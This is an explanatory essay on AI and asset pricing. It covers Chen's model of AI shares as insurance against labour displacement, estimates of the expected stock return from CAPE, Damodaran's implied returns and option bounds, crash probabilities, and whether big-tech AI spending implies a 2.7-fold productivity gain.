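In Chen's case, the owner of AI shares earns 5.8% in an ordinary year, well below the 10.4% on a safe bond, and about 150% in the year of a singularity. The low return in ordinary years is the price of insurance against a singularity. Other listed shares have an expected return of 9.9%, also slightly below the safe rate, because their dividends rise a little when the household is poor. The market as a whole has an expected return 1.1 points below the safe rate. Gârleanu and colleagues find that displacement raises the market premium because the established companies in their model lose profits,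 whereas the listed companies in Chen's model gain. The effect of displacement on the market as a whole therefore depends on whether listed companies mostly lose or gain from it.

Fear of AI can be one cause of high prices for AI shares. Someone who expects AI to ruin their career may have a better reason to buy these shares than someone who expects to be fine. But high prices don't show that investors are afraid, because expectations of higher profits would also raise prices.

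The expected return on AI shares is still positive in this model, mostly because the risk-free rate is so high. Chen's premium of −3.1 points cannot simply be added to a lower rate, such as the 2.7% real yield that Wachter and Wachter used, to get a slightly negative return. If his risk-free rate were 2.7% and displacement were just as likely and severe, investors would require a return of only about 1.6% a year on the market's dividends, which they would expect to grow by 2.5% a year. The price of the market would then be infinite, as it is in the formula D/(r − g) when growth exceeds the required return. To keep the price finite, the calibration would have to change, probably in the size or frequency of singularities.

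### Extinction and redistribution

The price gap narrows as extinction becomes more likely because, as Chen explains, AI shares have an advantage only in singularities that people survive. At a 1% chance of a singularity, AI shares cost 2.0 times as much as other shares relative to dividends if no singularities cause extinction, but 1.7 times as much if a fifth do.

This result depends on holding the total chance of a singularity fixed, so that every extra fatal singularity replaces one that would have left survivors. The last row of Chen's results above has a 0.8% annual chance of a survivable singularity and a 0.2% chance of extinction. The row with a 0.8% chance of a singularity and no extinction has the same survivable risk and the same gap, 1.7. Adding extinction risk on top of displacement lowers both prices by about 3% and hardly affects their ratio. This agrees with Andrews and Farboodi's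 finding that the probability of extinction cancels out when comparing payments on the same date.

Investors' expectations about government policy matter much more. Chen considers a larger singularity in which total consumption rises tenfold but the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves. AI shares would then be so valuable as insurance that no finite price would be high enough. If the government taxed 30% of the AI owners' consumption and wasted about a quarter of the proceeds, the household would consume 3.5 times as much as before the singularity. AI shares would then pay best when the household was rich, so it would want a positive premium for holding them. Two investors with the same forecast for AI could therefore disagree about whether AI shares are insurance if only one of them expects redistribution.

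### How far to trust the model

The model fits the data only loosely. Its price-dividend ratios, between 10 and 27, are far below the S&P 500's ratio of about 94, and no government bond pays 10% after inflation. Chen points out that the Nasdaq composite has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, roughly the gap his model produces for singularity probabilities between 0.5% and 1%. But he acknowledges that the Nasdaq includes many companies outside AI, that the S&P 500 contains a good deal of AI, and that part of the difference reflects earnings growth. We can't infer from this comparison how likely investors think a singularity is.

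More fundamentally, Chen assumes the household's loss instead of deriving it. In the model, dividends on listed shares add up to the whole economy's consumption, which leaves nothing for wages or the profits of private AI companies. A household that owned 70% of every listed company would receive 70% of total consumption both before and after a singularity, so its consumption would rise by 50%. Chen attributes the loss mainly to labour income, which does not appear separately in the model. AI shares serve as insurance only because Chen assumes the household loses even after counting its gains on them.

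That may not be true of the investors who set prices. Wealthy people own a large part of the stock market, and many of them would gain more from rising profits than they would lose in wages. If they determine the price of AI shares, the bottom row of the table of returns describes them better than the top one.

AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, working from Chen's outline and revising until it passed most of a set of tests he had designed. In the preface, which he wrote himself, Chen lists several faults, including gaps in the literature review and minor mathematical errors, and says that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written. According to that proposition, a sufficiently risk-averse household that cannot insure itself would rather block AI development, even if AI were more likely to help it than to hurt it. Chen says the proposition holds once extinction risk is left out. In that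 part of the paper, utility is negative at every level of consumption but zero at extinction, so extinction counts as better than any life. None of this affects the price-dividend ratios, and solving the pricing equation again for a 1% chance of a singularity gives the same 26.5 and 13.3.

### Can the public buy shares in AI laboratories?

Chen's household needs insurance because it cannot buy private AI capital. This was less true by December 2026 than when he wrote. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November. The company and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026). Up to 20% of the offering was for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell 2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had gone public in June and raised $75 billion (CBS News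 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Google and Meta, which build their own AI models, have been listed for many years.

OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not list in 2026, citing the safety work still to do (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) gives 2027 as the new date.

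Even at Anthropic, insiders and early backers still own most of the company. The offering included about 8.4% of all shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Lock-up agreements prevent existing holders from selling the rest immediately. As these agreements expire, the shares available to the public may rise to about 2.75 billion, a fifth of the company, by early February 2027. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' shareholders have a small indirect stake.

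People who buy shares after a company lists also miss out on the gains that earlier owners have already made. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, six months before the public could buy its shares. The price of a new listing already includes the profits that investors expect, so buyers are insured only against AI companies doing even better than expected.

Many households could not afford enough AI shares to insure themselves anyway. Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year and would lose a quarter of that, or $15,000, in Chen's singularity. AI dividends would grow by 220%, so the household would need to be receiving about $6,800 a year in dividends beforehand for the increase to cover the loss. At 26.5 times dividends, those shares would cost about $180,000, or three years' spending. People who live on their wages and have few savings are the most exposed to displacement,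 and they can least afford this insurance.

Owning shares in today's AI laboratories may also fail to protect investors against losses from AI. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2025) extends the 2012 model by letting investors buy into private companies. In the extended model, a few new companies make nearly all the gains, and each investor owns only some of the new companies. An investor can therefore hold a portfolio of start-ups and still miss the ones that displace everybody else. For example, shares in Anthropic would give little protection if the profits went to OpenAI or to a company not yet founded.

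### Evidence from past returns

If investors fear displacement, companies that suffer from new technology should have higher average returns than companies that benefit. *Automation and the displacement of labor by capital* (Knesl, 2023) tests this for automation. Knesl used a database of detailed job classifications to estimate how much of each company's labour machines could replace, a method described in an earlier version of the paper (Knesl, 2018). In his model, companies with many replaceable workers lose from automation even though it cuts their wage bills. Each company automates to get ahead of its rivals, but the rivals do the same, and competition then erodes everyone's profits.

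Share returns fit this account. In Knesl's data, companies with more replaceable workers did worse when automation technology improved, but their shares returned an extra 4% a year on average. That premium is larger than the 2.6-point gap in returns between other shares and AI shares in Chen's model at a singularity probability of 1%. It suggests that investors see leaps in automation as bad times and want higher returns for holding shares that fall during them. This is only indirect evidence that investors accept low returns on AI shares, because Knesl's companies differ in how replaceable their workers are, not in whether they sell AI.

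By contrast, *Labor-Technology Substitution* (Zhang, 2019) finds that companies with more workers in routine jobs have lower exposure to market risk and lower expected returns. Switching to machines disrupts business, which costs a company less when its cash flows are weak. Companies that still have routine workers can therefore benefit from replacing them during a slump, which makes their shares safer. The two studies measure labour differently and focus on different risks, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that the sign of a displacement premium can depend on how researchers identify the exposed companies.

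There is firmer evidence that displacement hurts profits. Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Creative Destruction*, used language models to compare the technologies that listed American companies described in their annual reports with the patents of other companies between 1997 and 2019. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to other companies' inventions was associated with a decline in profit growth of about 11% after one year and 29% after five. They found no clear effect on the average productivity of whole industries, though industries with more displacement had a wider spread between winners and losers. Their measure leaves out inventions by unlisted companies, which would have included OpenAI and Anthropic in those years if they had existed throughout, and it covers profits and not share returns. (Investors have also sold software shares for fear of competition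 from AI.)

Venture capital fits the theory less well. Young companies do the displacing, so funds that invest in them should be good insurance against displacement and earn less than the stock market. Gârleanu and Panageas find little sign of this in the data. On average, venture capital has returned more than listed shares in similar companies, namely small ones with high growth prospects. They explain the higher returns as compensation for the risk of missing the few big winners. In their model, commodities and real estate offer better protection because both old and new companies need them, so these assets should have lower expected returns than any kind of share. They consider this consistent with the returns of the past couple of decades. By that reasoning, land might protect someone who fears displacement by AI better than shares in a particular AI laboratory would.

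## What return do investors expect from shares now?

In autumn 2026, the main methods of estimating the expected return on American shares produced estimates from 1.3% to about 9% a year before inflation. None of the estimates was negative, but some implied that shares would earn less than government bonds. The estimates differ so much because nobody can observe an expected return. Economists either infer it from prices, by making assumptions about future profits or investors' attitude to risk, or ask people what they expect.

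### Earnings yields

The simplest estimate is the earnings yield, which is a year's earnings divided by the share price. Suppose companies reinvest a fraction b of their earnings E and pay out the rest, and suppose their new investments earn exactly the return r that shareholders require. Dividends are then (1 − b)E and grow at a rate of b × r, so the constant-growth formula gives

r = (1 − b)E/P + b × r

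which simplifies to r = E/P. Since profits tend to rise along with prices in general, economists treat the result as a return after inflation. It is too low if new investments earn more than shareholders require, as investors in AI presumably hope.

The estimated return depends heavily on which earnings one uses. The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, uses the inflation-adjusted average of the past ten years to smooth out booms and recessions. *Historically, stocks have offered a big premium over bonds* (Tully, 2026) uses the past twelve months instead, and analysts often use forecasts for the next twelve. The final column below subtracts 2.86%, the yield on ten-year inflation-linked government bonds in late September.

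| Earnings used | Price-earnings ratio | Earnings yield | Yield minus real bond yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past ten years (9 September) | 40.3 | 2.5% | −0.4 |
| Past twelve months (26 September) | 26.2 | 3.8% | +1.0 |
| Forecast for next twelve months (5 November) | 17.7 | 5.6% | +2.8 |

Tully puts the long-run average of the middle figure at about 3.5 points. Much of the drop came from a 1.1-point rise in the real yield on bonds between early March and late September. The same measure was negative for part of the period from 1999 to 2001.

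The top and bottom rows differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether the recent rise in profits will last. Analysts raised their estimates of 2026 earnings by 34% during the year, while share prices rose by 7%, according to figures cited by 24/7 Wall St. Average profits over the past ten years are therefore much lower than those of the companies investors are now buying. On 20 November, Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) showed that forward ratios had fallen considerably, especially for seven large technology companies (the Magnificent 7), while CAPE was still very high.

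CAPE also has technical faults. Accounting rules make companies immediately deduct research spending from profits, and large one-off write-downs depress average earnings for years. Dino Palazzo of the Federal Reserve Board argues in *The CAPE that Cried Wolf* that these distortions explain the ratio's false alarms since the 1990s, according to The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026). The usual ratio also compares the prices of today's index members with the earnings of past members. Rui Ma and colleagues, whose abstract The Capital Spectator also reprints, corrected this, and their version explained over half of the variation in ten-year returns in periods not used to fit the model. That is impressive, but even a century of data contains only ten separate ten-year periods.

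Leger estimates a return of 1.3% a year over 16 years, based on the historical relationship between CAPE and later returns. Such forecasts usually assume that high ratios will come back down. If CAPE fell over ten years from 40.3 to 32.6, its average over the past decade, annual returns would be about 2.1 percentage points lower. Leger stresses that the ratio is a poor guide to returns over the next one to five years.

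His forecast is about 4 percentage points below the yield on a ten-year government bond. If investors generally shared it, few would hold shares, except perhaps as insurance against displacement. Most investors probably don't share it, because they expect profits to grow faster than they did in the past. His forecast, which is based on past data, could still be right.

### Returns implied by forecast profits

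Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, starts from forecasts of future profits rather than past ones. Every month he takes the payments that companies in the S&P 500 can be expected to make to shareholders, C<sub>1</sub> next year, C<sub>2</sub> the year after and so on, and finds the rate r at which they add up to today's price:

P = C<sub>1</sub>/(1 + r) + C<sub>2</sub>/(1 + r)² + …

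*Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows* (Damodaran, 2026) reports that investors expected shares to return 8.99% a year at the start of October 2026. The ten-year government bond yielded 5.29%, so the equity premium was 3.70 percentage points. Assuming inflation of about 2.4%, roughly the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds, the expected return after inflation was 6.4%.

This is the return investors expect only if they believe the forecasts. Damodaran calculated that the same share prices in December 2025 gave premiums from 3.59% to 5.83%, depending on which measure of payments he used. Forecasts may also leave out rare disasters. If they left out a 1% annual chance that AI would wipe out shareholders, the true expected return would be about 7.9% instead of 9.0%.

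The change over the year is easier to interpret than the level, because Damodaran used much the same method throughout. Between January and the end of September, the expected return rose from 8.41% to 8.99%, but the bond yield rose more, so the premium shrank by about half a percentage point. In Barro's model, growing fear of a disaster lowers the return on bonds and raises the premium. The data therefore show no sign that investors became more afraid of an economic catastrophe in those months, though interest rates move for many other reasons.

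### A lower bound from option prices

Option prices give an estimate of expected returns that doesn't require profit forecasts. A put option pays when the market falls below a set price, and a call option pays when it rises above one. Together, the prices of puts and calls with many different set prices show how much investors will pay for a dollar received only if the market ends at a particular level. *What is the Expected Return on the Market?* (Martin, 2016) uses these option prices to calculate a minimum for the equity premium.

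His method uses risk-neutral probabilities, which are ordinary probabilities multiplied by M × R<sub>f</sub>. They add up to one but give more weight to futures in which investors need money. In the earlier example, where a boom and a slump are equally likely, M is 1.12 in the slump and R<sub>f</sub> is 1.042, so the slump has a risk-neutral probability of 58%. Anyone can calculate these probabilities from option prices without knowing M.

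Let var* be the variance of the market's return under these probabilities. From the definitions,

var*(R)/R<sub>f</sub> = E[M × R²] − R<sub>f</sub>

Since E[M × R] = 1, the covariance of M × R with R is

cov(M × R, R) = E[M × R²] − E[R]

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

E[R] − R<sub>f</sub> = var*(R)/R<sub>f</sub> − cov(M × R, R)

The left side is the equity premium. If the covariance is zero or negative, the premium is at least var*(R)/R<sub>f</sub>, which depends only on market prices. Martin calls this assumption the negative correlation condition.

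The condition requires M to fall by a larger percentage than the market rises. It holds for any investor whose wealth is all in the stock market and whose risk aversion is at least one. If risk aversion is exactly one, the premium equals the bound. Martin knows of no model designed to fit the data in which the condition fails, and he lists Barro's and Wachter's models among those that satisfy it. He notes that it would fail for an asset such as gold, which tends to do well when investors are badly off.

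Displacement could make Martin's lower bound fail for shares too. In the earlier example where AI makes investors poor while shares rise to 120, the true premium was −3.4 points, but Martin's formula applied to the same prices gives a "lower bound" of +3.8 points. The bound is calculated from a variance, so it cannot be negative, whatever investors fear. It therefore cannot be used to test whether investors hold shares as insurance against AI, because it assumes that they do not.

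The square of the VIX, a closely related index of the volatility that option prices imply over the next month, roughly approximates the bound. It slightly overstates the bound because the VIX gives more weight to puts that protect against large falls. *Week of 5/4/2026* (Xu, 2026) gives a VIX of 16.9% at the start of May 2026, near a three-month low. Figures in Saxo's *Options Brief* (2026) imply a VIX of about 19% on 20 July. The minimum premiums are then about 2.9% and 3.5% at a yearly rate, compared with Martin's long-run average of about 5% and a peak above 20% in 2008.

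Those summer values were probably too low by early November. Damodaran's *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell by 4% on 5 November, more than three times the typical daily movement that a VIX of 19% implies. Option prices usually jump after such a fall. In the October 1987 crash, Martin's measure rose sharply, while measures based on price-earnings ratios hardly moved.

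Martin also argues that the true premium is usually close to the minimum. *Recovering Risk-Neutral Moments from Options* (2026) tests this again over horizons of one to six months, measuring the variance differently, and also cannot reject it. But this is weak support because monthly returns are so erratic. Shiraya, Yamakami and Yamazaki (2026), in *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices*, predict returns better by estimating M itself from S&P 500 options.

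### Asking people

A simpler method is to survey investors, company finance chiefs or professional forecasters. This assumes that people report an average over all outcomes, rather than the outcome they think most likely, and that they invest accordingly. But Martin cites work by Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer, who found that the returns people expect in surveys are negatively correlated with the returns they later get. Survey respondents also tended to expect low returns when the standard predictors indicated high ones.

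Bank forecasts are cruder evidence of the same kind. In December 2026, Wells Fargo predicted that the S&P 500 would rise by up to 15% in 2027, which would be its fifth straight year of gains (International Business Times, *Wells Fargo Sees S&P 500 Rallying Up to 15% in 2027*, 2026). Since 15% is the top of the range, the bank's average expectation must be lower. The bank also warned that limits on AI infrastructure, tighter monetary policy and the dominance of a few companies could make the market more volatile.

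### Where the estimates disagree

| Method | Horizon | Expected return per year | Premium (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE yield | A decade or more | 2.5% after inflation | −0.4 |
| Leger's forecast from CAPE | 16 years | 1.3% before inflation | −4.0 |
| Damodaran's implied return | Life of the shares | 9.0% before inflation | +3.7 |
| Martin's bound, from the July VIX | One month | Not estimated | At least about 3.5 |
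| Wells Fargo's forecast | Calendar year 2027 | Up to 15%, without dividends | Not estimated |

Some of the disagreement comes from the different time horizons. An investor can expect a good year and a poor decade without contradiction. In the late 1990s, price-earnings ratios pointed to low long-run returns while Martin's measure pointed to high returns over the next year, and he suggests that both could have been right.

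But the CAPE estimate and Damodaran's are both for long-run returns, and they differ by about 4 percentage points a year after inflation. Over 16 years, $100 would grow to about $148 in today's money at the lower rate and $270 at the higher one. The low figures use past profits and the high one uses forecast profits, so choosing between them depends largely on whether AI will produce the earnings that analysts expect.

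### Why prices are high relative to earnings

A high price-earnings ratio need not mean a low expected return. *A Macroeconomic Perspective on Stock Market Valuation Ratios* (Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri, 2026) points out that workers now get a smaller share of what companies produce, and that companies have invested relatively little. Together, these changes raise share prices relative to earnings even if expected returns and growth rates stay the same.

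This happens because shareholders receive earnings minus whatever the company reinvests. Suppose a company earns 5 a year, reinvests 3 and pays a dividend of 2. If it grows 4% a year and investors require a 7% return, its shares cost 66.7, or 13 times earnings. If the company could grow just as fast while reinvesting only 2, the dividend would be 3 and the shares would cost 100, or 20 times earnings. Buyers would still expect to earn 7%. On this account, a further shift of income from workers to shareholders, which many people fear AI will cause, could keep the ratio of price to earnings high indefinitely.

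In *Connecting Stock Market to Labor Market During the AI Boom*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Lansing and Nucera (2026) find that four economic variables largely account for changes in the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) since 1961, including most of the rise since 2022. The most important is the noncyclical rate of unemployment, the rate that remains when the economy is in neither a boom nor a recession.

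Lansing and Nucera suggest that employers value a new worker much as investors value a share, because hiring costs money now and brings in profits later. Suppose a worker brings in $10,000 a year more than they cost and has a 10% chance of leaving each year. If the employer requires a return of r, the worker is worth $10,000/(r + 0.10), which is about $55,600 at a required return of 8% and $62,500 at 6%. The same fall in the required return would double the price of a share whose dividends grow at 4% a year. Lower required returns and higher expected profits per worker both make shares more expensive and hiring more attractive. By this reasoning, low noncyclical unemployment should go with a high CAPE.

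The finding makes the AI boom look less unusual, but it does not show what investors expect to earn. A change in either required returns or expected profits could move both quantities, and the two explanations have opposite implications for future returns. Both series also change slowly, so six decades of data contain only a few independent swings, and a close fit could partly reflect shared trends.

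AI might even break the relationship. If companies became more profitable because they needed fewer workers, share prices would rise while hiring became less worthwhile. The old relationship accounts for most of the rise since 2022, which is weak evidence that investors are not betting on this. The evidence is weak because the noncyclical unemployment rate would barely reflect job losses that investors foresee but that have not happened yet.

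### Forecasters who expect a fall

Capital Economics, a research firm, expects shares to lose money. In August, its adviser John Higgins said that CAPE had risen by more than 12 points since the start of 2023, which accounted for just over two thirds of the market's gains. *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* reports that he called this a sign that the rally might be in its "blow-off" phase, the last steep climb before a bubble bursts. But he conceded that the forward price-earnings ratio, then about 21, was less alarming than its dotcom peak of over 24.

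In November his colleague Vicky Redwood forecast that the S&P 500 would fall 12% by the end of 2027, to 17% below its early October peak (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). She expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10% in 2028, because AI companies will not earn enough revenue to justify more. She thinks share prices will fall before investment does, and that technology shares will do considerably worse than the rest.

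Redwood is betting against what investors in general expect. If they agreed with her, prices would already have fallen. Damodaran's estimate of the expected return is about 9% a year, including a dividend yield of about 1%, which would put the index 9% higher by the end of 2027. Redwood's forecast is about a fifth below that level. It can be right only if most investors are misjudging AI revenue, or if something happens that they could not have foreseen.

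Even if the market does fall by 12% in 2027, this will not show that Redwood was right about the expected return being negative. With an expected rise of 9% and volatility of about 19% a year, the chance of a result at least that bad is about one in six.

### The chance of a crash

Option prices also contain information about larger falls, but the probability of a crash calculated from them, called the risk-neutral probability, is not the probability investors believe. If a dollar is worth three times as much to investors after a crash as in an ordinary year, a 2% chance of a crash appears in option prices as almost 6%. BSIC's *Risk Neutral Density Estimation from Option Prices* (2026) explains that risk-neutral probabilities contain no information about expected returns, because they are calculated as if investors expected every asset to earn the risk-free rate, but that they show how investors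 view uncertainty and extreme outcomes.

To get back to real probabilities, we have to assume how risk-averse investors are. Martin (2015) does this in an earlier version of his paper for the chance that the market rises or falls over a given period. The table below applies the same idea to July's volatility of about 19%, assuming that the market's return follows a bell curve on a log scale, that investors hold only shares, and that the risk-free rate exceeds the dividend yield by 4 points.

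| Fall in the S&P 500 after one year | Risk-neutral probability | Real probability, risk aversion 1 | Real probability, risk aversion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 35% or more | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% or more | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

These figures are too low, especially for the biggest falls. Puts against large crashes cost more than a bell curve would justify, a pattern known as the volatility smile, so actual option prices imply a higher chance of a crash. The comparison between columns is more reliable. The same option prices are consistent with a one-in-thirty chance that the market loses a quarter of its value or with a chance below one in a hundred, depending on how much investors dislike losses.

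The historical record suggests a higher risk. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, Mitra and Rapach (2026) count five falls of more than 25% in the S&P 500 since the middle of the twentieth century, or about one every fifteen years. These falls are measured from peak to trough and can take more than a year, so they are more common than losses of the same size over exactly twelve months.

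### What a crash would do to spending

When share prices fall, shareholders feel poorer and spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. Mitra and Rapach estimate it from how much wealth households have, how much of it is in shares, and how much less people spend for each dollar they lose. They find that the effect has become stronger over time. They project declines in consumption that are large by historical standards if the S&P 500 falls by 25%, 35% or 50%.

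Suppose households own shares worth twice their yearly spending, and cut spending by three cents for each dollar they lose. A 25% fall in share prices would then reduce consumption by 0.25 × 2 × 0.03, or 1.5%. A 35% fall would reduce it by 2.1%, and a 50% fall by 3%. Consumption normally varies by only about 1% from year to year, so any of these would be a serious shock. But even the largest is far milder than Barro's disasters, in which output per person fell by 15% or more.

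The losses from smaller reversals look manageable. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data centres alone have raised American GDP by 0.3%, and that data centres and the accompanying stock market boom have together raised it by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The model is roughly symmetrical, so losing both booms would undo these gains, but faster than they built up. Redwood estimates that the past year's rally added 0.4% to GDP, and expects slower growth in 2028 but no major downturn.

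A strong wealth effect should also raise the equity premium, because it ties falls in share prices more closely to falls in consumption. That makes it harder to explain the fall in Damodaran's premium during 2026 by a change in investors' attitudes to risk alone.

### Disappointment and harm

Almost all of these warnings are about AI disappointing investors. Mitra and Rapach worry that investors will become pessimistic after massive spending on a new technology. In October, Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) gave finance experts' views on whether AI puts the economy at risk. Jonathan Parker of MIT considered what would happen if AI proved less profitable than expected, and others discussed debt and chip suppliers financing their own customers. None of the published comments discussed AI working well and hurting people.

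The fear that AI will disappoint and the fear that it will cause harm can have opposite implications for share prices. Redwood calculates that AI companies' revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify their planned investment. She accepts that this is possible, but says it would disrupt existing businesses and jobs much faster and more severely than anyone has seen so far. She expects shares to fall partly because she doubts that revenue will grow this much, though she still thinks AI will raise productivity by about 1% a year. Someone who expects AI to displace workers on a huge scale therefore has less reason than Redwood to predict a crash in AI shares.

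Finance experts have also considered whether AI could succeed and do damage. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* describes a scenario in which machines take white-collar jobs and "Ghost GDP" appears in the national accounts without circulating through the economy. The center asked its finance panel whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the value of companies with many white-collar employees, and the panel was unconvinced. The question did not cover what would happen to the employees.

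Index options are broader in one respect, because a put pays after a large fall whatever caused it. Fear of an AI catastrophe would raise the price of puts only if investors expected the catastrophe to hit the market before the options expired, and expected to survive and be paid. The VIX covers only the next thirty days.

Displacement that raised profits might instead show up in the prices of call options, because investors who expected to lose their income in an AI boom would pay extra for a contract that paid off if the market soared. Shiraya and colleagues cite studies consistent with this, which found that investors value payoffs after very large market gains more highly than standard models predict, and that buyers of calls that pay only after such gains lose money on average. But researchers described this pattern as early as 2010, long before the AI boom, and attributed it to people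 who use calls to hedge other positions.

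## What growth would justify current spending on AI?

According to Wachter and Wachter, the largest builders of AI infrastructure need their sector to become about 2.7 times as productive to break even on what they plan to spend between 2024 and 2027. If managers expect at least to recover their costs, we can infer from the amount they spend how much they expect AI to achieve. Economists call this way of inferring beliefs from actions revealed preference. Evidence from spending is partly independent of share prices because it comes from the people who run the companies rather than those who trade the shares.

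### From spending to productivity

A company that wants to make money keeps adding data centres until the last one only just covers its cost. The yearly cost of a unit of capital is the return that investors require, r, plus depreciation, δ, the share of its value that the equipment loses each year. Wachter and Wachter write the AI sector's output as z<sup>1−α</sup>K<sup>α</sup>, where K is capital, z is productivity and α is one third. Companies then stop investing when

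α(z/K)<sup>1−α</sup> = r + δ

The left side is the output added by the last unit of capital. If r and δ are fixed, z/K is also fixed, so companies that become twice as productive want twice as much capital. A jump in the capital they want therefore implies a proportionally equal jump in productivity, or at least a belief in one.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter put the 2026 total at $755 billion, a figure taken mostly from the companies' own forecasts, and estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. Investment from 2024 through 2027 would then total $2,452 billion.

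They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it. Suppose the companies now want m times as much. In the first year they must buy $620m billion minus the $465 billion that survives from before, and in each of the next three years they must replace a quarter of the new total. Spending over the four years is then $(1,085m − 465) billion, which equals $2,452 billion when m is 2.69.

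Jessica Wachter explained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026) that the companies' earnings would have to rise by roughly the same factor by 2030. She said such a gain is not unusual for a single listed company but would be unusual for so many large ones at once.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. Wachter and Wachter give the 2.2 for slower depreciation, and the other figures below the first row follow from their equations.

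| Assumption | Productivity gain needed |
|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's main case | 2.7 times |
| Spending in 2027 stays at the 2026 forecast | 2.4 times |
| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year, not 25% | 2.2 times |
| The required return fell from 15% to 10% | 2.2 times |
| Companies already see a 50% yearly chance of another boom | 1.9 times |

There is some evidence for slower depreciation. According to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's September call with analysts, Oracle said that customers had renewed or taken over every expiring contract for its AI chips at 20% above the original prices, and that most of these chips were at least four years old. A fall in the required return is less likely, since real interest rates rose during 2026.

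The last row matters most. Companies may be building partly to have capacity in place if a future breakthrough comes. Wachter and Wachter rule this out before 2028 to simplify the calculation. They say that allowing for it would make the gain "somewhat" smaller, but in their equations it can remove almost half of the gain.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The AI sector produced only about 3.1% of the economy's output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP. This is the "moderate" scenario. Wachter and Wachter get the other two scenarios by assuming that a further boom of the same size has a 50% chance of happening in 2029 and again in 2030.

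| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% |

Only the 5% comes from the spending data. The probabilities reflect complete uncertainty about whether a boom will happen, and nothing in the companies' accounts supports 50% over 10%. The average of the three outcomes is about 26%, and more than half of it comes from the singularity.

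After 2030, the chance of a boom drops to 4% a year, the figure Wachter and Wachter derive from the S&P 500's dividend yield. Their derivation treats the whole index as the AI sector and attributes all of its expected 7% dividend growth to booms. Subtracting the 2.5% ordinary growth they assume elsewhere would lower the chance to 2.7% a year. With the 4% figure, AI's expected contribution to GDP in the moderate scenario rises to 30% by 2050, with an 80% chance of a result between 5% and 58%.

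### Spending by December 2026

The companies are spending slightly more than Wachter and Wachter forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that, at the end of October, the four companies other than Oracle expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, compared with the forecast of $690 billion. They had already spent over $515 billion in the first nine months. Oracle spent $28.5 billion in the quarter to August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026), compared with a forecast of $65 billion for the whole year. The five-company total will probably be around $800 billion. Using that figure in the formula raises the required gain only from 2.69 to 2.73.

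The estimate for 2027 matters more, because it makes up 44% of the four-year total and no company has given a figure. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, close to Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $985 billion.

Money may become a constraint. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, was $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments. As such contracts fall due, spending will increasingly reflect what managers believed when they signed them rather than what they believe now.

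### Why companies might spend too much

Wachter and Wachter's main alternative explanation for the spending is that managers are too optimistic. They write that if the boom fails to arrive, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

Companies could also overspend because they are racing each other. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $500 billion to the winner. If each correctly puts its chance of winning at 20%, each will spend up to $100 billion, for a total of up to $500 billion. If each puts its chance at 40%, together they will spend up to $1 trillion, twice what the market is worth, even though all of them have judged the technology correctly.

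Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company, assuming that it expects to be the only survivor. The required gain is then 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. These figures show that every company is betting on a large increase in its own business. But a company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, which adds nothing to GDP.

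Some spending on AI may be meant to protect existing profits. According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and investors worried that AI was hurting the search business. If Alphabet would lose much of its search profit without AI, investing in AI could be worthwhile even if the company's profits never rose above today's level.

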